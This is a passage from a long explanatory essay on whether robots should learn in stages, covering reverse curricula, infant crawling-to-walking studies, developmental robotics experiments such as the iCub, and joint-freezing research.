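Agia's version of the product rule accounts for the state the robot is in when it starts each skill. It multiplies the skills' chances of success from those states, then averages the product over the states that might arise. A chain of skills is possible only if the states in which one skill can end overlap with those from which the next can begin. Agia trained the skills separately, then used a planner to choose how to perform each one so as to maximise the predicted product. On two fairly simple simulated tasks, this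 planner came close to the success rate of one that tried out its candidate plans in the simulator, and took roughly a ten-thousandth of the time.

A robot could open a door 99 times in 100 and still end up too close to the frame to walk through, which seriously complicates the mastery claim. A useful mastery test therefore has to check where the robot finishes, so its designers need to know what the robot will do next. Published measurements of skill chains on real robots show how much the finishing position matters.

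### Finding the reward in training

Multiplication causes a different problem when a robot learns by trial and error. Suppose it has k choices at each of n steps, only one sequence of choices works, and the reward comes only at the end. A robot that chooses at random needs about k<sup>n</sup> tries to find the reward once. With four choices and ten steps, that is about a million tries. If the robot could find the right choice at each step before moving to the next, it would need at most k tries per step, or nk in total, which is 40 in this example.

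Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this argument to train a small wheeled robot to shoot a ball into a goal. At first they placed the robot and ball anywhere on a simulated field, but the robot almost always drove off the field without scoring and had not learned the task after a week of computing. They then started it near the goal and moved it further away as it improved, a method they called Learning from Easy Missions. The policy it learned in simulation scored in about 60% of nearly 100 tests on the real robot.

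Asada and colleagues' calculation assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the trainer knows exactly which positions are closer to success. They point out that a robot with such complete knowledge would have nothing to learn. In the experiment, they used the size of the goal in the camera image as a rough guide.

The gap between a million tries and 40 comes from getting feedback on each part of the task. An easy-to-hard order is only one way to provide that feedback, so the gap doesn't prove that simple skills should come first. Another of Simon's examples shows this. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs only about 500 and can set the dials in any order.

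A trainer could instead reward the robot for partial progress, though this can go wrong. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that has to put a ring over a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first.

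The million-try figure also applies only if the robot starts with no idea what to do. Suppose demonstrations have already taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time at each of the ten steps. It will then complete the task and receive the reward in about 11% of attempts. The exploration argument is therefore very strong for a robot that starts from nothing, but much weaker for one that starts from a broadly pretrained model.

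### How reliable should a skill be before training moves on?

The figure of 40 tries assumes that once the robot has learned a step, it never gets that step wrong. Real skills sometimes fail, and this is the best mathematical argument for the mastery claim. Suppose a robot has learned ten steps and is practicing the eleventh, starting every episode from the beginning. If each earlier step works 90% of the time, the robot reaches the new step in only 35% of episodes, compared with 90% of episodes if each earlier step works 99% of the time.

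To practise the new step 1,000 times, the robot needs about 2,870 episodes if each earlier skill is 90% reliable, and about 1,110 if each is 99% reliable. Raising the earlier skills to 99% first saves about 1,760 episodes, which is worthwhile if the extra training takes 500 episodes but not if it takes 5,000. Episodes that fail early still give the robot some practice at the early steps.

The right success threshold for a skill depends on how much training the last few percentage points take and how much later training they save. A skill the robot must perform in every later lesson deserves a high threshold, while one that appears only in the final lesson may not. The calculation doesn't justify requiring 99% success on every basic skill.

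### Starting near the goal

A trainer can avoid losing episodes to failures in earlier steps by starting each episode just before the step the robot needs to learn. In this method, called a reverse curriculum, the robot first learns the last step, from a position one move away from success. It then starts one step earlier, and once it gets that step right, it already knows how to do the rest. The later steps can still fail. If ten of them follow and each works 90% of the time, a correct move leads to the reward in only 35% of episodes, but that is still much better than a wrong move, which never does.

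Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used this method on an Atari game on which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million moves. Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and first started the program a single jump from the key. Then they moved the start back to halfway up the last ladder, then to just before the skull, and so on to the beginning. The program eventually scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

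Salimans and Chen say that this reduces the learning time from exponential to quadratic, while Asada and colleagues say it becomes linear. Both are right, because Salimans and Chen count individual moves and Asada and colleagues count attempts. Attempts that start further from the goal take more moves. In the example with four choices and ten steps, the 40 attempts contain at most 220 moves.

Florensa and colleagues gave a simulated arm one example of the finished state, such as a key already in its lock, instead of a recording. The arm made short random movements away from that state to find new starting positions. They kept the positions from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and mixed in some old ones to prevent forgetting. With ordinary training from positions all over the workspace, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only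 when it started very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions.

These results are good evidence that the choice of starting point can make an otherwise impossible task learnable, but they don't support teaching a robot to open doors first. If a robot has to open a door, cross a room and set down a tray, a reverse curriculum teaches it to set down the tray first and to open the door last. In a reverse curriculum, "easy" means close to the goal, whether or not the skill is basic.

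The methods also disagree on how much mastery to require. The five-level curriculum in *RMTL* (2026) lets a robot gripper advance only when it reliably solves its current level. Salimans and Chen moved the start back as soon as 20% of attempts matched the recording. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) proposes a fixed timetable that doesn't depend on the success rate. Salimans and Chen had tried fixed timetables and found that adjusting to the program's progress was crucial on their game. Some kind of check therefore seems useful on hard tasks, even if the pass mark is low.

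*Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested a more flexible rule on six simulated tasks. The program moves the start further from the goal after repeated success and closer after repeated failure. If the robot gets stuck between the two thresholds, the program tries a harder start anyway. On a task of lifting an object to a target in the air, the final success rate rose from 0% to 100%. On one of the mazes, it rose only from 62% to 63%, because ordinary training could already find the goal.

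They also tried choosing among the same starting points at random. On the lifting task, average success over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 with their rule, 0.79 with random choice and almost zero with no help. Random choice did slightly better than their rule in a small grid world with a locked door, but their rule did clearly better on the other four tasks. Order helped on most tasks, but nearly all of the benefit on the lifting task came from letting the robot practise the later stages at all.

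A robot that has passed a threshold may still need to return to easier practice. A further test used a pair of tasks with only a few widely spaced starting points. A version of the rule that could advance but never go back succeeded 12% of the time at placing an object on a shelf, compared with 61% for the full rule.

All of these methods need to put the robot and its surroundings into a chosen state. A simulator can do this instantly, but with a physical robot, someone would have to put the half-turned key back in the lock before every attempt, thousands of times. Florensa and colleagues' method also needs a task that the robot can undo by moving at random, which rules out tasks such as cracking an egg.

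## What infants carry over from crawling to walking

The formulas for multiplying success rates show how much a reliable skill helps, but not whether practicing one skill makes a learner better at the next. People who want robots to learn in stages often point to babies, who sit, then crawl, then "cruise" along the furniture, then walk. A baby taking its first steps has usually spent months crawling, so if robustness gained on a simple skill carries over to a harder one, we should see it in new walkers.

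Karen Adolph, a developmental psychologist at New York University, has studied since the 1990s whether babies who can judge what is safe to crawl down can also judge what is safe to walk down. She concluded that they can't, and have to learn this again when they start walking.

### Slopes and drop-offs

Adolph and her colleagues use two adjustable devices. One is a ramp that tilts from flat to 50 degrees. The other is a pair of platforms, one of which sinks to leave a drop of up to 90 centimetres, more than the babies' height. An experimenter stays beside the baby and catches it if it falls.

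A drop that is easy for one baby may be impossible for another, so Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, began by finding each baby's limit. They increased the drop by three centimetres after a success and reduced it by two centimetres after two falls or refusals, until they found the largest drop the baby could manage at least two-thirds of the time. This took about 44 trials per baby. They then tested the baby at several heights, including a "risky" drop six centimetres beyond its limit and the full 90 centimetres. The mother encouraged the baby to come down in one set of trials and discouraged it in another.

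The important comparison was between 11 crawlers and 10 new walkers, all 12 months old. The crawlers had been crawling for 4.3 months on average. The walkers had crawled for 3.5 months, which was not significantly less, and had then been walking for 1.4 months. If crawling teaches babies what an edge means, both groups had had a similar chance to learn it.

The new walkers nevertheless tried to walk over the risky drop on 55% of trials with encouragement, and on 64% when their mothers told them not to. For the 90-centimetre drop, the figures were 45% and 30%. Crawlers of the same age and 18-month-olds who had been walking for about five months rarely attempted either drop. The new walkers could still crawl, but they almost never got down on their hands and knees instead.

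In an earlier experiment on the same kind of drop-off, Kretch and Adolph (2012) found in *Cliff or Step?* that new walkers stepped off the 90-centimetre cliff on half of their trials. The babies may have been tempted by the toys and snacks that adults were offering. Karasik and colleagues removed the treats from the test trials, and many babies still went over.

In slope research published in 1997, Adolph followed the same babies from their first weeks of crawling until after they had learned to walk. While crawling, they gradually learned to refuse slopes that were too steep, but when they began walking they went down those slopes and fell. They needed weeks of walking to become careful again. Adolph also tested them in both postures in quick succession on a 36-degree slope. The same baby would refuse to go when she started it on hands and knees, then plunge down when she stood it up. Age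 can't explain that difference, and neither can the possibility that early walkers are bolder than babies still crawling at the same age, so this is the best evidence that the judgement depends on posture.

### How far the learning reaches

Adolph (2000) uses these results to rule out the explanations that babies avoid edges because they fear heights or have learned that empty space can't hold them up, since either would make them avoid edges in every posture. She proposes that each posture is a separate balance problem with its own variables to control, so babies learn to sit, crawl, cruise and walk along four separate learning curves. Babies experienced at sitting but new to crawling showed the same pattern, judging gaps better when sitting.

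Within a posture babies already knew, however, their learning did carry over to new surfaces and conditions. In the slope study, everyday crawling made babies better at judging steep ramps, even though the ramps were new to them. When experimenters put slippery Teflon-soled shoes on experienced 18-month-old walkers, the babies became unsure even of gentle slopes and started taking their mothers' advice.

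The closest equivalent in robotics to switching from crawling to walking is a change of body or gait, such as giving legs to a robot that learned on wheels. Opening a door and loading a dishwasher use the same arm, so Adolph's results do not predict that practice at one would fail to help with the other. Her experiments also measure whether babies know what they can do, not how well they do it. Crawling could build strength and coordination that help with walking, even if babies have to learn again what they can do.

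According to a summary from SRCD, a society of child-development researchers, Adolph advises taking special care when a baby has just learned a new skill, because the baby can't yet tell safe ground from risky ground. The same precaution makes sense for a robot whose engineers have just changed how it moves.

### Evidence that something does transfer

Other researchers have found new walkers to be much more careful. Some of their evidence comes from the "visual cliff", a table with a sheet of strong glass over an apparent drop. Witherington and colleagues reported in 2005 that new walkers avoided the drop more consistently than crawlers of the same age. But the researchers counted a baby as crossing only when all four limbs were on the glass, so a baby that leaned out onto the glass and then retreated counted as cautious, even though it would have fallen at a real edge.

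Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour*, used a real 75-centimetre cliff and a harness that stopped any fall after five centimetres. They tested each of 102 babies once at this cliff and once at a similar cliff filled with water. At the dry cliff, 31% of the crawlers and 36% of the walkers fell, which is not a significant difference. The walkers who fell and those who didn't both averaged 1.86 months of walking experience. This fits poorly with Adolph's account, in which walking practice teaches walkers to be careful.

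Burnay and colleagues conclude that crawling practice had taught the walkers instead, and that their results refute the idea that nothing transfers. Their data are too imprecise to show this. Among walkers of the same age, each extra month of earlier crawling multiplied the odds of avoiding a fall at the dry cliff by an estimated 1.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.42, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly negative.

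A better test is to follow the same babies from crawling to walking. The first author did this with 25 babies for a doctoral thesis, *Infants’ relationship with drop-offs and water environments* (Burnay Rodrigues de Morais, 2020). If judgement did not transfer at all, falls should have increased sharply when the babies began to walk. At the dry cliff, six of the 25 fell as experienced crawlers and five as new walkers. Of the 16 who came back as experienced walkers, two fell. Between the first test and the second, three babies got worse and four improved.

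This is the strongest evidence for transfer, but the babies were two months older at the second test and had already been on the platform, so familiarity may have helped them. In the larger study, walkers new to the cliff fell more often (36% against 20%), despite having more walking practice on average. With samples this small, that gap could also be due to chance.

The two research groups also gave babies different amounts of space and time to be careful. Karasik and colleagues stood walkers on a platform 90 centimetres long and gave them up to 30 seconds. Burnay and colleagues started them two metres from the edge and allowed up to two and a half minutes once they reached it. At the water cliff, 21 of the 29 walkers who stayed safe sat down at some point, and none of those who fell did. Burnay and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the babies sat because they had noticed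 the danger or noticed it because they sat. If sitting helped them notice it, this older skill would be useful as a fallback, without having taught them anything about walking.

Burnay and colleagues explain that babies remember what an edge is and only have to recalibrate, or relearn what their new way of moving can handle. That would explain mistakes at drops slightly beyond a baby's limit, but not why a baby would walk off a cliff taller than itself, since a small calibration error couldn't make that drop look like a step.

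Even the thesis found that babies' learning was quite narrow. In another of its experiments, 77 babies could crawl or walk down a gentle ramp into deep water. More experienced babies were no more likely to stop before the water reached their chins, and a larger share of babies went that far than had fallen off the water cliff. The babies had apparently learned to avoid edges but not deep water.

### Soccer robots that trained on babies' footsteps

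From their first steps, babies stop and start, curve, step sideways and double back, even on open floor. Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, used simulated robots to test whether this variety helps, because a baby already takes about 2,400 steps in an hour of free play, and a few extra minutes of training in a laboratory would make little difference.

Ossmy and colleagues filmed 90 babies in a playroom and mapped every step. They joined four-minute stretches from 15 of the babies into a one-hour course for a simulated humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom. The robot already had a hand-designed walking program, and training adjusted 25 of its settings, such as step length and how high the foot lifts. Training rewarded the robot for covering ground towards each target and penalized it for falling or overshooting. Other robot teams trained on squares, circles or straight lines,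 and one team kept the original settings. Every team had the same kicking and teamwork skills. Each pair of teams then played 1,000 soccer matches, with three points for a win and one for a draw.

| Training paths | League points (maximum 12,000) | Goals per match |
|---|---|---|
| Babies' paths | 9,701 | 2.43 |
| Squares | 7,463 | 1.03 |
| Circles | 6,602 | 1.21 |
| Straight lines | 2,927 | 0.20 |
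| No training | 400 | 0 |

The team trained on babies' paths lost only 75 of its 4,000 matches. But its course was also much longer than the geometric ones, and more like soccer, which is full of turns and sudden stops. Ossmy and colleagues ran a second tournament to address the difference in length. They sorted the other 75 babies into five groups of 15 and made a course of the same kind from each group. The team whose course varied widely in path shape, step direction, walk length and number of stops scored 11,786 points out of a possible 15,000. A team whose course had many stops and changes of direction, but little variety in shape or length, scored 3,655.

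This is good evidence for practising a basic skill in varied ways, at least in simulation. It also shows that robustness on a simple task can help with a harder one, since better walking won soccer matches. Walking helped because it is part of soccer, much as avoiding collisions was part of chasing for Brooks's toy cars. Nobody tested whether the better walkers would have learned to kick or pass faster.

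The tournaments did not test the effect of training order, because each team trained on one kind of course throughout. To test it, researchers would have to train two teams on the same paths, one going from straight to winding and the other in shuffled order. Babies' practice seems closer to the shuffled order, since they try curves before they have perfected straight lines.

### Babies who never crawl

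Some babies skip a stage. The *WHO Motor Development Study* followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, and 4.3% of them never crawled on hands and knees. About 90% reached five of the study's six milestones in the same order. According to Healthed's *Babies almost all try crawling*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does not consider crawling a useful milestone. Emily Oster, an economist who writes about parenting research, finds no solid evidence that crawling is uniquely important for later development, and notes that some babies go straight to walking.

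So hands-and-knees crawling is not necessary for learning to walk. Some basic experience may still be necessary, because many babies who don't crawl in the usual way scoot on their bottoms or roll instead. Most also get practice on their feet. *Locomotor Experience in Infants* reports that ten babies observed at home had several months of upright practice, including falls, before they walked alone. Babies don't seem to need a fixed amount of crawling either. The walkers Burnay and colleagues tested ranged from those who had never crawled to those who had crawled for almost seven months.

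These children are still a poor control group, because whatever led them to skip crawling may also have affected how they walked. Even among babies who do crawl, the effect of practice is hard to isolate, because a baby who has crawled for longer is usually also older, stronger and more practised at other things. Franchak et al. (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants’ Everyday Motor Experiences*, recorded babies at home with wearable sensors for up to ten hours and found that older ones sat and stood more and moved in more varied ways.

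Researchers can, however, give some babies extra practice and compare them with others of the same age. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* reports that newborns trained to crawl on a miniature skateboard crawled in a more mature way at nine months, adjusted for early birth, than two comparison groups, but it found no effect on walking. A study from about 40 years earlier reported that full-term babies who began daily supported crawling at four months both crawled and walked sooner. Extra crawling practice therefore improves crawling fairly dependably, but the evidence that it helps with walking is mixed.

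## Robots trained in infant-like stages

Since about 2000, researchers in a small field called developmental robotics have trained robots in infant-like stages, in which the robots start with few abilities and gain others as they learn. With a few lines of code, researchers can lock a robot's elbows to test whether it learns to reach sooner without using them, an experiment they could not do on a baby. Most of these projects show a robot completing its stages. A few compare it with a robot trained without stages, and the results are mixed.

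### How developmental robotics works

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. Developmental roboticists apply this idea to robots. Lungarella and Gomez describe the aim as starting a process of development rather than simply programming a system to solve a particular task.

The robot usually begins with a few reflexes, such as closing its hand on anything that touches the palm, and a program that records which movements go with which sensations. Nobody gives the robot a task, so it also needs something to make it move. Mark Lee's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales uses novelty. The program gives each new sensation a high excitation score, which falls with time and repetition. The robot attends to the sensation with the highest score and repeats the movement that went with it. If the sensation comes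 back, the program stores a link between the two. When nothing new is happening, the robot makes spontaneous movements, which researchers call motor babbling.

If the robot could use every joint and sense from the start, there would be too many combinations to explore this way. Babies avoid some of this difficulty because their abilities are limited. A baby's field of view is only about 30 degrees wide at two weeks and about 60 at ten weeks. Developmental roboticists copy such limits, which they call constraints. They might lock some joints, blur the camera image, switch off the sense of touch or leave only one toy on the table. The first three simplify the robot but not its environment, as Brooks recommended.

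### Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate

The Aberystwyth group introduced its general method in *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007). As Lee, Law and Hülse (2013), in *A Developmental Framework for Cumulative Learning Robots*, explain it, the method works like this:

1. The researchers list the robot's possible constraints, impose all or nearly all of them, and choose an order for removing them.
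2. The robot acts. It babbles, repeats whatever produces something new, and stores what it finds.
3. The program adds up the excitation across everything the robot senses. When the total settles at a low level, the robot has learned most of what it can under the current constraints, and this stage is saturated.
4. The program lifts the next constraint, which makes new experiences possible, and the cycle starts again.

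Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *A Developmental Learning Approach of Mobile Manipulator via Playing*, turn the third step into a formula. If G(i) is the total excitation in round i of training, the program lifts a constraint when

G(i) < 0.02 and |G(i) − G(i − 10)| < 0.5

The first condition means that very little is new, and the second means that the total has not changed much over the last ten rounds. The second condition is loose with these settings, since excitation could fall from 0.5 to almost nothing in ten rounds and still meet it.

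One robot had wheels, an arm and two cameras. Its program first improved the robot's blurred vision, then let it move its eyes, then its shoulder and elbow, then its wrist and gripper, and finally its wheels. Through practice, the robot learned to pick up toys within reach of its arm, and then toys it had to drive to. However, it used one network to relate what it saw to its arm and another to relate what it saw to its wheels. It could have trained the wheel network first, or both together, so its success does not show that the arm needed to come first.

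Meng, Lee and Chao (2007), in *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, ran the cycle on a simpler robot, a two-jointed arm that swept across a table. Its fingertip sensor was off at first, so it pushed objects away without detecting them. The arm swung back and forth between its rest position and its body until this stopped being novel, then began to explore the edges of its reach. By trial 100 it had found about 85% of the places along the edge. When it stopped finding new ones, the program switched on the fingertip sensor. The arm then stopped when it met an object and touched it repeatedly. If there were several objects, it touched each in turn. This routine came from the novelty rule alone, without being programmed.

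Meng and colleagues also compared coarse and fine versions of the map where the arm stored what it learned. The robot filled the coarse map quickly but moved less accurately with it, while the fine map took much more exploration to fill. They found it best to start with the coarse map and switch to finer ones later. They don't say how much longer the robot would have needed with the fine map alone.

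The cycle imposes an order but does not require a set success rate. A robot reaches saturation when practice stops producing anything new. Lee and colleagues treat this as high competence, because everything the robot experiences now matches its expectations, but the robot may have run out of things to learn from while still bad at the task. Moving on at that point can be sensible. In the button-pressing example, a 95% threshold would hold the robot back forever, while a rule based on reaching a plateau would move it on.

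### An iCub learns to reach

The most complete demonstration of staged learning used the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, trained it to progress from random movement to picking up and stacking objects, roughly following a baby's first months. They used 15 of the robot's 53 degrees of freedom to move its eyes, neck, waist, shoulders and elbows.

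Babies gain control of their eyes and head before their arms and trunk, so Law and colleagues unlocked the robot's joints from the head down. They unlocked the neck once the robot's control of its eyes passed a threshold, and the arms and waist once it could direct its gaze well enough. The robot learned its early reaching in simulation, where it could not damage itself, starting with ten minutes of blind arm movement inside a simulated womb.

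| Minutes on the real robot | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves its eyes towards objects |
| 20 | Moves its eyes and head together |
| 60 | Reaches for what it sees |
| 120 | Turns at the waist to bring objects within reach |
| 140 | Touches objects repeatedly |
| 160 | Points at objects out of reach |
| 170 | Explores what it can do with objects |
| 210 | Puts one object on top of another |

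When training ended after 230 minutes, the hand could reach to within about a centimetre of a target, which is accurate enough for this robot to grasp objects six to eight centimetres wide. But it was slow. In one typical reach, the hand arrived more than a minute after the target appeared. In a companion paper, *From Saccades to Grasping* (2014), Law and colleagues report that the robot went from babbling to grasping in under three hours.

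The robot's object play gives a small example of transfer. The robot stored each discovery as a situation, an action and a result. Eighteen seconds into one session, it touched a green object and recorded what happened. By 50 seconds it had several similar records, which the program combined into a general rule for touching an object of any colour in any place. The robot first grasped the object just before two minutes. It then discovered carrying when it reached somewhere else while still holding the object. It didn't need to learn carrying from scratch, because carrying is reaching with something in the hand. Law and colleagues made this learning easier by building in a grasp reflex and letting the program generalise from very few examples.

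### What happened without the stages

Law and colleagues considered it not feasible for the robot to learn with all 15 joints at once. They tested parts of the programme without stages, but not the whole programme.

In one test, the robot's neck was unlocked at a different time in each of seven one-hour sessions, with the times ten minutes apart. When the neck was unlocked from the start, the robot couldn't learn correct head movements until it had some control of its eyes, and trying to learn both at once slowed it down. It learned the most about moving its head when the neck was unlocked after 10 to 20 minutes. This is good evidence that order helped, because the robot had less time to practise head movements in those sessions than when its neck was unlocked from the start. But there seems to have been only one session for each unlocking time, so small differences could be due to chance.

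Another test shows a problem with requiring a robot to master each skill before starting the next. Law and colleagues gave the robot only one thing to look at, placed straight ahead. With its neck locked, the robot learned eye movements for only about half of its field of view and then stopped improving. When they unlocked the neck, the target appeared at new places in the camera image as the head turned, and coverage rose to about 80%. Practicing head movements, the harder skill, had improved the robot's eye movements. If the robot had needed 70% coverage before it could move its head, it would have stayed at the first stage indefinitely.

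For reaching, Law and colleagues compared three ways of learning, then measured how far the hand travelled to each of 24 targets:

- **With the womb stage.** The robot returned to arm positions it had found in the womb and made small movements there while watching its hand. Its hand then travelled 7.5% further than a straight line.
- **Without the womb stage.** The robot watched its hand in the same way, but only at positions it happened to reach while practising. Its hand travelled 49.5% further than a straight line.
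- **With neither.** The robot learned only from its attempts to reach targets, and its hand travelled 79.5% further.

The early stage clearly helped, but perhaps not because it was easy. Babbling in the womb tended to leave the arm near the limits of its reach, so the robot later practised across the whole space rather than mainly in the middle. A list of widely scattered starting positions might have worked just as well. The robot also seems to have had ten minutes of extra practice in the womb that the other two robots didn't get.

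The largest difference was in how much the robot had to remember. To touch anything within reach and point at anything beyond it, a simulated robot that could generalise stored 19,244 records without stages and 227 with them. Without stages, every combination of event and action could produce a record. Stages can therefore greatly reduce what a robot has to sort through, but having fewer records does not necessarily make it better at reaching.

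Law and colleagues had the robot learn to use its arms and waist at separate times, because otherwise it could not have determined which joint had caused which change in what it saw. The robot could learn the two skills in either order, so this part of the programme did not require the simpler one to come first.

### Stages that depend on one another

Ugur, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Staged Development of Robot Skills*, designed a system in which each stage uses what the robot learned in the one before. Their robot, an arm with a hand, started out able to move its hand towards an object and close its fingers when it touched something.

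In the first stage, the robot varied its arm movements and grouped them by what its hand felt. This gave it basic actions, such as pushing and grasping. In the second stage, it tried those actions on different objects and learned to predict their effects. It could then plan towards a goal, such as making a ball disappear. In the third stage, it learned longer actions by imitating a person.

Imitation is difficult because the robot may have no single action that matches what the person does. Ugur and colleagues therefore divided the demonstration into smaller goals that the robot already knew how to reach. Parents help babies in a similar way, using large, simple movements with pauses between the steps, which psychologists call motionese. In earlier work, the robot had learned from an expert who knew how it worked. Ugur and colleagues then brought in three people without that knowledge to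 see how they would adapt their teaching.

The third stage needs the first two only because Ugur and colleagues designed it that way. Ordinary imitation learning requires neither a set of basic actions nor predictions of their effects. Their main contribution was to make the three stages work together on a real robot, rather than to compare it with one trained another way. Their design does help with transfer, because the robot keeps its basic actions as separate parts and reuses them. Brooks's layered robots did something similar, but engineers wrote their layers by hand.

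### Letting the robot choose the order

In most of these systems, researchers choose the order of the main stages, though people often misjudge what will be difficult for a robot. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher at the French institute Inria, and his colleagues developed a method that bases the order on how the robot's learning is going. The robot predicts the result of each action, and the program tracks how quickly these predictions are improving for each kind of activity. This rate is called *learning progress*, and the robot favours the activity where it is highest.

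Suppose a robot dog can push a wall, bat at a hanging toy or watch a flickering screen. Its predictions are wrong 1% of the time for the wall and 50% of the time for the screen, and neither rate is changing. For the toy, its error rate has fallen from 40% to 30% over the last hundred attempts. The robot will bat at the toy because it chooses the activity where its predictions are improving fastest, rather than the one that surprises it most (the screen) or the one it predicts best (the wall). Once it has learned all it can about the toy, its predictions stop improving and it moves on.

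This produces a curriculum without anyone deciding which activities are easy or setting a pass mark. It also leads the robot to leave a skill it cannot improve and return to it later if other learning has made improvement possible. In that respect it is more flexible than a fixed list of constraints.

Oudeyer and colleagues tried the method on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in a playroom. The dog began with unorganised activity and later concentrated on particular things it could do, with no programmed timetable. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* points out that the dog chose among ready-made behaviours and did not learn to control its joints. The dog also picked 30% of its actions at random. The experiment shows that learning progress can produce an order, but not that this order is better than others.

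Some later robots also practised without being assigned a particular task. One arm learned to build a tower without being rewarded for stacking, though it already had programmed movements for picking things up and putting them down. *Modeling Play in Early Infant Development* describes a simulated arm that chose points on its own body to touch. It learned the easy ones first, but it probably would have done so under almost any practice schedule.

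### Freezing and freeing joints

The idea of locking a robot's joints comes from the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. He proposed that people learning a new movement first hold some joints stiff, usually those furthest from the trunk, and free them as their control improves. Finally, they learn to use forces such as the natural swing of a limb. Adults learning to ski or use a racket show something like this pattern, and babies first reach with their elbows locked.

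But a joint can stop moving for other reasons. Newborns make stepping movements that disappear after a few months and return around the time they learn to walk. Researchers first took the pause as an example of freezing. Later work showed that babies' legs were gaining weight faster than their muscles were gaining strength, so an engineer who copied the pause in a robot would be copying a side effect of growth.

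Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze tested Bernstein's idea on a small humanoid robot that learned to swing. In *Adaptivity through Physical Immaturity* (2002), they proposed that starting with fewer joints would let the robot explore more efficiently, even if it did not lead to the best final performance. Their early experiments supported this. In *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom* (2002), they disturbed the robot as it swung and found that gradually freeing the joints was no longer enough. The robot had to refreeze some joints and then free them again.

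They returned to the problem in *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations*, where a single round of freezing joints and then freeing them failed to give the best performance. They suggest that a disturbance that knocks the robot out of a stable pattern may make it return to using fewer joints. This fits the curriculum experiment by Aphale and Singh described earlier, in which a robot did much better when it could go back to easier practice. Both results support letting a robot revisit earlier stages, rather than expecting it to master a basic skill once and move on.

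A similar experiment in 2005 seemed to go against staging altogether. Veskos and Demiris, in *Developmental acquisition of entrainment skills in robot swinging*, hung a small humanoid from a bar. Each joint followed an oscillator, a program that produces a repeating rhythm and adjusts its timing to the robot's swing as seen by a camera. They measured the largest swing each arrangement produced, in the camera's units:

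| Joints in use | Largest swing |
|---|---|
| Knees only | 61 |
| Hips only | 163 |
| Hips first, knees added later | 190 |
| Both from the start, separate rhythms | 201 |
| Both from the start, linked rhythms | 206 |

The staged robot's swing was about 8% smaller than the best result, and it took far longer to settle into a steady rhythm. Adding the knees before the hips had settled didn't remove the disadvantage. Freezing joints is supposed to help a robot search for good control settings, but Veskos and Demiris chose the settings themselves, so this robot did no learning. The experiment shows that delaying the use of a helpful joint hurts performance, but not whether faster learning would make up for it. Veskos and Demiris planned to add a learning program to find out.

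A throwing experiment suggests when starting with a simple skill might help. Kawai describes a soccer robot that first moved all the relevant joints together, so it had to learn only when to release the ball. The program then gradually freed the joints and searched for the best timing of each. This was fast on a real robot because the best throw with the joints moving together was already close to the best throw overall. If the two had been very different, the first stage would have left the search far from the best throw.

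### When the order appears by itself

Even if freeing joints in order helps, engineers may not have to program it. In *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization*, Stulp and Oudeyer (2017) trained a simulated six-jointed arm to reach for targets with every joint free from the start. In each round, the program tried 20 random variations on its current movement. It then used them, giving more weight to the better ones, to set the next movement and how much to vary each joint. If varying the shoulder had brought the hand closer to the target, the program varied the shoulder more in the next round.

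For an arm with human proportions, the shoulder accounted for 56% of the variation by the seventh round. The next joint's share peaked at round 18 and the third's at round 27. Without a preset timetable, the program explored the shoulder first because a small turn there moves the hand a long way, so adjusting it brings the largest early improvement. While the shoulder is still changing, the last joint hardly matters. In a separate test, Stulp and Oudeyer moved the shoulder to two random angles and checked which brought the hand closer to the target. Moving the last joint as well changed which angle was better only 2% of the time.

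The pattern changed with the arm's proportions. When all the segments were the same length, exploration was spread much more evenly across the joints. When the human proportions were reversed, so that the short segments came first, exploration of the third joint peaked first and the shoulder was one of the last. An order that suits a human arm may be wrong for a robot with different proportions.

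Stulp and Oudeyer wanted to explain the pattern, not to find the fastest way to learn, so they did not compare this arm with one whose joints they unlocked on a schedule. Their result still weakens the argument that robots should be made to learn in stages because infants do. Babies who use their shoulders before their elbows and wrists may be following a built-in timetable or just learning efficiently. If they are learning efficiently, an engineer who gives a robot a good learning method may get the same stages without imposing them. The iCub gave a hint of this too, as it learned little head control until its eyes were ready, even when its neck was left unlocked.

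### Bodies that change shape

Other researchers change the robot's body as it develops. In 2011 Josh Bongard, of the University of Vermont, reported about 5,000 simulated evolution trials in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*. In simulated evolution, a computer tests a population of robot controllers, keeps the best, makes slightly altered copies of them and tests again. Bongard's controllers had to move a robot towards a light. The final robot walked on legs, but in some trials it began with a legless body like an eel's.

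Evolution went through four phases. Early on, robots started life without legs and grew them while they moved. In later phases they spent less of their lives without legs, and by the last phase they had legs from birth. All the controllers therefore ended up in the same legged body, whatever route they had taken, which makes the comparison fair.

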